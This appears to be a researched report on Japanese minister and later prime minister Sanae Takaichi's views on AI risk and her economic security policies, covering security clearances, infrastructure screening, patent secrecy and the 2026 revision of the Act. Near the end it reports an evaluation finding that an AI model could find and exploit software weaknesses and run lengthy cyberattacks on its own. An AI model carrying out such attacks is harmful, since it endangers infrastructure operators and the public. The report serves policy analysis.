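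Takaichi left office two months later, so she had little chance to influence the answer. The group held its sixth meeting on 26 December 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, when her successor, Minoru Kiuchi, was minister.

### Her view of AI risk

Takaichi took AI risk seriously from the start, but the risks she named came mainly from people misusing AI or handling information carelessly. On 11 May 2023 she warned that researchers who used AI to develop materials or biotechnology might leak sensitive results. On 26 May, speaking explicitly as economic security minister, she repeated the warning and added risks to personal data, intellectual property, public safety and democracy. She also told the council that a technology stays in use once released, and that policy had to assume it would.

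Disinformation seems to have concerned her most, judging by the detail she went into. She was impressed by reports that Taiwan's government, companies and experts could correct false news within two hours. In June she said speed mattered because a fake video after an earthquake or flood could delay an evacuation or a rescue and lead to deaths. She said Japan already had a system for giving accurate information to foreign audiences and needed one for its own citizens. The Fujitsu project deals with the same problem, but nothing in the minutes shows that she asked for it.

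On 4 August 2023 she also pointed to voluntary safety commitments by American AI companies and said Japan should coordinate its response with other major countries, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategy Council's Fourth Meeting* (2023). A year later she said safety was becoming more important as AI grew more capable.

The minutes of the council's first seven, ninth and eleventh meetings record no remarks by her about a loss of human control over AI or a catastrophe caused by it. In a discussion among experts after the August 2024 meeting, however, one thought autonomous weapons needed regulation. Another discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Because nobody could predict its risks, this expert suggested a law that would either expire on a set date or have to be reviewed regularly.

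Her silence is weak evidence of what she believed. Most of these speeches lasted a few minutes and introduced an agenda that officials had prepared, and she may have said more in parliament or to reporters. Her list of risks was also close to the government's. Cabinet Office slides from March 2024 list crime, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks, disinformation, copyright, education and jobs. The minutes are therefore fairly good evidence of which risks she was prepared to raise as a minister, but much weaker evidence of how her views differed from the government's.

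## Her case for technology as national security, and the rules on secrecy and screening

In November 2022 Takaichi gave the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, which advises the prime minister on economic strategy, a short paper called *Strengthening National Power Through Science, Technology and Innovation* (2022). It connects her science post with her economic security post, and its argument comes down to four premises:

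1. Japan relies too heavily on other countries for goods such as chips and batteries, and this has already done harm.
2. Japan gains strength by leading in selected technologies or making itself indispensable in them.
3. The state must therefore choose these technologies and help to pay for them.
4. Japan must stop what it gains from leaking abroad.

Takaichi did not number the steps, and she argued for some more than others. She gave a reason for the first but supported the third mainly by listing government programmes.

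### Dependence on other countries

She wrote that, for some goods, overdependence had already threatened people's survival, daily life or the economy. She gave no examples, but the shortages of cefazolin and chips fit the description. No government seems to have caused either shortage on purpose. In 2022 there was therefore a good case for stockpiles and second suppliers, but less evidence that other states would restrict supplies to exert pressure.

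That evidence has since grown. A government paper, *Towards the Further Promotion of Economic Security* (2025), lists China's export controls, which require exporters to get a licence and so let Beijing decide who receives a material. China imposed controls on gallium and germanium in August 2023, graphite in December 2023, antimony in September 2024 and seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more rare earths and on rare-earth technology.

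A more serious objection is that she focused on the wrong risks. During the 2022 debate, the Constitutional Democratic Party suggested shifting the focus from technology and patents to industries such as energy and food, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the spring of 2026, a crisis in the Middle East disrupted supplies of naphtha, an oil product used to make plastics, and raised fears about the supply of dialysis materials. Naphtha was not one of the 16 critical products. The episode supports her first premise but also suggests that a country may suffer more from lacking a basic material than from trailing in quantum computing.

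### Leading in selected technologies

Takaichi wanted the government to identify the areas where Japanese science was superior or indispensable and then plan a "winning path" for them. In her paper, she names AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, materials and green technology, and promises a strategy for nuclear fusion. She expected the results to bring growth, help solve global problems and counter threats to the country.

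China's rare-earth controls are good evidence that a lead of this kind gives a country power, but Japan may find that power harder to use. In April 2026 a member of a METI advisory committee complained that Japan had indispensable products but did not make good use of them, according to METI's *Update on Economic Security Policy* (2026). The member suggested a tool like the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets the EU restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on it.

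But in the same months Japan issued joint statements with Canada, France, Australia and the EU criticising export restrictions on critical minerals. Withholding its own materials from a rival would undermine that position. Its lead would then serve mainly as a deterrent, which works only if other governments believe Japan might withhold them anyway.

A country also has to make money from a technical lead. In the Cabinet Secretariat's *Minutes of the Expert Council's Sixteenth Meeting* (2026), one member says that Japan talks endlessly about patents but creates little from its intellectual property. Another, who advises start-ups on using their intellectual property, had little hope of government help because the government's policy tried to cover everything and had no priorities.

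### The state's role

The economists' objections to subsidies apply to the third premise, but there is also a dispute about state control. The Communist Party argued in 2022 that the Act would give the state too much control over private companies. Some companies now have nearly the opposite complaint. At the same June 2026 meeting, one member reported that firms wanted the government to say no clearly when it disapproved of a deal. A company can tell a foreign customer that the law forbids a sale, but struggles to explain a vague request from officials to be careful.

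Another member said that some executives wanted clearer rules because they could get caught between two governments. If a foreign state punishes a Japanese company for following Japan's security policy, the company wants its own government to defend it. The same member insisted that restrictions be kept to the minimum necessary. These companies may therefore accept a stronger state role if the state also takes responsibility for the consequences.

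### Why she wanted secrecy rules

Takaichi's paper argues that free research depends on cooperation between countries under common rules, and that Japan should promote openness and research security together. This is plausible, because foreign partners may refuse to share sensitive results with a country that cannot protect them. But rules that protect results can also limit who joins a project and what researchers publish.

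She could also point to two recent leaks, which the Defence Ministry had announced on 26 April 2024. On 8 May, as the minister responsible for the state secrets system, she told senior officials that the leaks were a grave matter that could ruin years of work, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Minutes of the Twelfth Cabinet Committee on Protecting Secrets* (2024). Yet a 2013 law already protected the leaked information and required background checks for people who handled it. The leaks are therefore better evidence for her concern about secrecy than for background checks as the solution.

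### The 2024 security clearance law

Two days later, Parliament passed a second law on security clearances, which are government checks that a person can be trusted with protected information. The 2013 law covers information that other countries would class as "top secret" or "secret", mainly on defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. It left out less sensitive information, which other countries class as "confidential" (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2024). The new law covers this information when it concerns economic security.

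According to JST, the government hoped the law would bring Japanese companies more business and more joint research with Europe and the United States. The Japan Times (2024) also expected the law to make international research projects easier to join.

Takaichi had a larger part in this law than in the 2022 Act. The panel that designed it held its first meeting in February 2023, and she attended the tenth on 17 January 2024, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Minutes of the Security Clearance Panel's Tenth Meeting* (2024). On 30 January Kishida told her to speed up preparations for the bill. The cabinet approved it on 27 February, and she was the minister in charge of it in parliament. The governing parties and the main opposition party, the Constitutional Democrats, voted for it on 10 May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Diet Enacts Security Clearance Bill*.

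The law applies to information that the government holds, not to a company's own trade secrets. Suppose a ministry has studied which electricity substations an attacker could most easily disable, and wants an engineering firm to help protect them. The process has five steps:

1. The ministry designates the study as critical economic security information.
2. It checks that the firm can store the study safely.
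3. The firm names the employees who need to see it, and they decide whether to consent to a check.
4. The Cabinet Office investigates those who agree.
5. The ministry decides whether each of them can be trusted with the study.

The investigation covers seven matters: the employee's links to espionage, terrorism or similar activities; criminal and disciplinary records; past mishandling of information; drug use; mental illness; drinking; and finances. It also covers basic details, including nationality, of close relatives and people who live with the employee.

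Anyone who leaks the information or obtains it unlawfully faces up to five years in prison. Conspiring to do either, or inciting others to, can bring up to three years. If a leak could do especially serious damage, the government can instead protect the information under the 2013 law, which raises the maximum to ten years. These figures come from a Japanese campaign group's handout opposing the bill (Peace Forum, 2024).

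### Privacy and the right to refuse

Critics feared that the government could declare almost anything secret and so weaken the public's right to know. Takaichi replied that the government would apply the law so that the scope of secrets did not grow "immoderately", according to the news service Nordot. This does little to answer the criticism, because the government would also decide what counted as immoderate.

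Her officials gave a better answer on privacy. On 31 July 2024 she told an advisory council that the new checks would reach more private employees than the old ones, and asked it how to protect their privacy. The Cabinet Office's *Security Clearance Assessments* (2024), which officials presented at that meeting, proposed several safeguards:

- Investigators may not ask about beliefs, lawful political activity or trade union work.
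- They may not record irrelevant information that they come across.
- An employee's answers go to the government, and the employee's boss does not handle them.
- Employers may not use the result to judge someone's performance.

Workers can refuse a check, but they have weaker protection if they do. Peace Forum pointed out that an employer who punishes them for refusing faces no criminal penalty. It may also be hard to tell punishment from a legitimate transfer off a project that requires clearance. The panel's draft final report had a section on preventing unfair treatment, and the Cabinet Office issued guidelines in May 2025 on which staffing decisions count as misuse, according to the lawyers Ueda, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025). Workers may still have to challenge their employer to benefit from these rules. Takaichi's reply in Nordot's report concerns the scope of secrets and does not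 address this problem.

In *Unresolved Issues for a "Usable" Security Clearance Law* (2024), the researcher Hirohito Ogi questioned whether the panel's plan would meet the business needs that had prompted it. Ogi also thought many people wrongly expected the law to help the defence industry, with which it had little to do. The clearance system started on 16 May 2025, after Takaichi had left the post. In June 2026 a member of the expert council said that every government employee needed a clearance and that preparations were nowhere near complete.

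### Screening infrastructure equipment

To guard against foreign sabotage, the 2022 Act requires an electricity company to send its ministry a plan naming the supplier before it introduces a new control system. If the ministry sees a serious risk, it can recommend changes and then order them. The lawyers Matsumoto and Ishikawa explain that suppliers must disclose where they make the equipment and name any foreign government bodies that account for at least a quarter of their sales.

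Takaichi oversaw the preparations for screening, which began in May 2024, and its first four and a half months. The original Act covered 14 industries, including electricity, water, railways, telecommunications and finance, but not port services. In July 2023 a cyberattack stopped container handling at the port of Nagoya for more than two days, and in 2024 parliament added port transport as a fifteenth industry.

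This closed a gap in the list, but screening mainly protects against untrustworthy suppliers. It does less to stop criminals from later breaking into equipment that was safe when installed. A separate law of May 2025 addresses such attacks more directly by having infrastructure operators and the government share information about them.

The government had designated 257 operators by 31 July 2025, according to the expert council's January 2026 proposals. Ministries received 972 notifications between the start of screening and 31 March 2025. These figures show how much the system was used but don't measure whether it made services safer. But the council reported that operators had tightened their precautions during reviews, for example by controlling who could enter the places where suppliers developed equipment.

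Operators complained about the paperwork. Officials found that some companies had already bought and installed machines by the time they notified the ministry, so a late objection could waste the investment and delay the service. They also found it unclear whether a company had to notify the ministry when its subsidiary built a system on servers and software from outside suppliers. The council recommended earlier consultation and a clear duty to report such systems.

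### Secret patents and other ways to stop leaks

Patent offices normally publish applications so that others can learn from them, which is a problem if an invention would help a foreign army. Japan now screens applications in 25 fields of technology for sensitive inventions. The Cabinet Office can keep an invention secret, and the inventor may still get a patent later.

The patent review system started in May 2024 and had led to 90 reviews by 31 March 2025. The expert council concluded that the system was achieving its aim of preventing leaks through patent applications. This cannot be established from the number of reviews alone, since a review may end with a decision to publish the application as usual.

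Technology can also leave the country through employees, research partners or foreign investors who buy companies. In June 2024, while Takaichi was still minister, the expert council proposed safeguards for research programmes that receive public money. In December 2025 the government issued procedures for research security. METI's guidance for companies, revised in April 2026, covers leaks through foreign factories, staff, joint research and detailed technical work with business partners, with examples and a checklist.

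The government also tightened its control of foreign investment after Takaichi became prime minister. On 22 April 2026, two ministers recommended that an Asian private equity fund abandon its purchase of a machine-tool maker. In May, parliament approved a committee of several ministries to screen foreign investments, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan OKs Bill to Establish Japan's Version of CFIUS* (2026). Japan modelled the committee on CFIUS, its American counterpart.

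### Her argument as prime minister

Takaichi kept making this argument as prime minister, though in a more competitive tone. When she ordered the revision of the 2022 Act on 7 November 2025, she again began with supply. *Council for the Promotion of Economic Security* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025) records that she wanted Japan to rebuild its shipbuilding industry, secure critical minerals and protect medical services. She also promised growth through bold investment against possible crises.

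On 19 December she told the government's AI strategy headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power". In 2022 she had presented technology partly as a way to solve global problems. Now she wanted government and business to "launch a counteroffensive" in AI, with over 1 trillion yen of public investment, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). She also asked officials to arrange an international summit in Japan that would discuss the risks of AI.

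In June 2026 she presented a 370-trillion-yen long-term spending plan meant to steer investment into sectors that strengthen economic security, according to The Business Times' *Japan's PM Takaichi unveils 370 trillion yen long-term spending plan* (2026). In a November video message she promised bold policies to attract investment and talent in fields such as AI and semiconductors, according to *Japan Minister Seeks Public-Private Economic Security Collaboration* (2026).

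### The 2026 revision of the Act

The expert council delivered its proposals on 30 January 2026, and most of them became law. Parliament passed the revision on 10 June, and the government promulgated it a week later, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *On the Deliberation of the Revision Bill* (2026). Its provisions take effect in stages over about 18 months. The main changes are:

- **Services:** The government can support services that a critical product needs, such as laying undersea cables or launching satellites. Japan might have plenty of cable and still lose its connections if it relied on foreign companies to lay and repair it.
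- **Medicine:** Infrastructure screening will cover some major hospitals and the body that will run shared systems for medical records and prescriptions.
- **Research:** More public research funds can use councils like the K Program's.
- **Projects abroad:** The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation can take stakes that absorb losses before private investors lose money. Refuelling bases for ships are one example in Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026).
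- **Advice:** The government will set up an economic security think tank and a council where it can share secrets with companies.

The Liberal Democrats, the Constitutional Democrats and several other parties voted for the revision. In *Revised Economic Security Act Passed* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper accused the government of mobilising companies and researchers for its security strategy and of following America in dividing the world economy into blocs.

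Some of the government's advisers doubted the new bodies would work. One member of the expert council did not understand how the council with companies would function, and had heard business leaders say they no longer expected anything from the state. The think tank will overlap with a technology institute that the Cabinet Office was already planning. The expert council wanted the two to merge soon, but the minister, Kimi Onoda, wanted to see how both performed first.

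Committees in both houses also asked whether infrastructure screening could cope with cyberattacks by advanced AI. They named Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that an early version could discover and exploit software weaknesses by itself and carry out attacks that would take human professionals days.

Data security was the main January proposal that did not become law. The experts wanted to protect sensitive personal data, such as genetic and location records, and the large amounts of data in cloud services and data centres. They had not settled which data to cover or how to avoid burdening companies that use it. The lower house added a clause requiring the government to promptly study further security measures, and officials told the expert council in June that data security was among the urgent cases.
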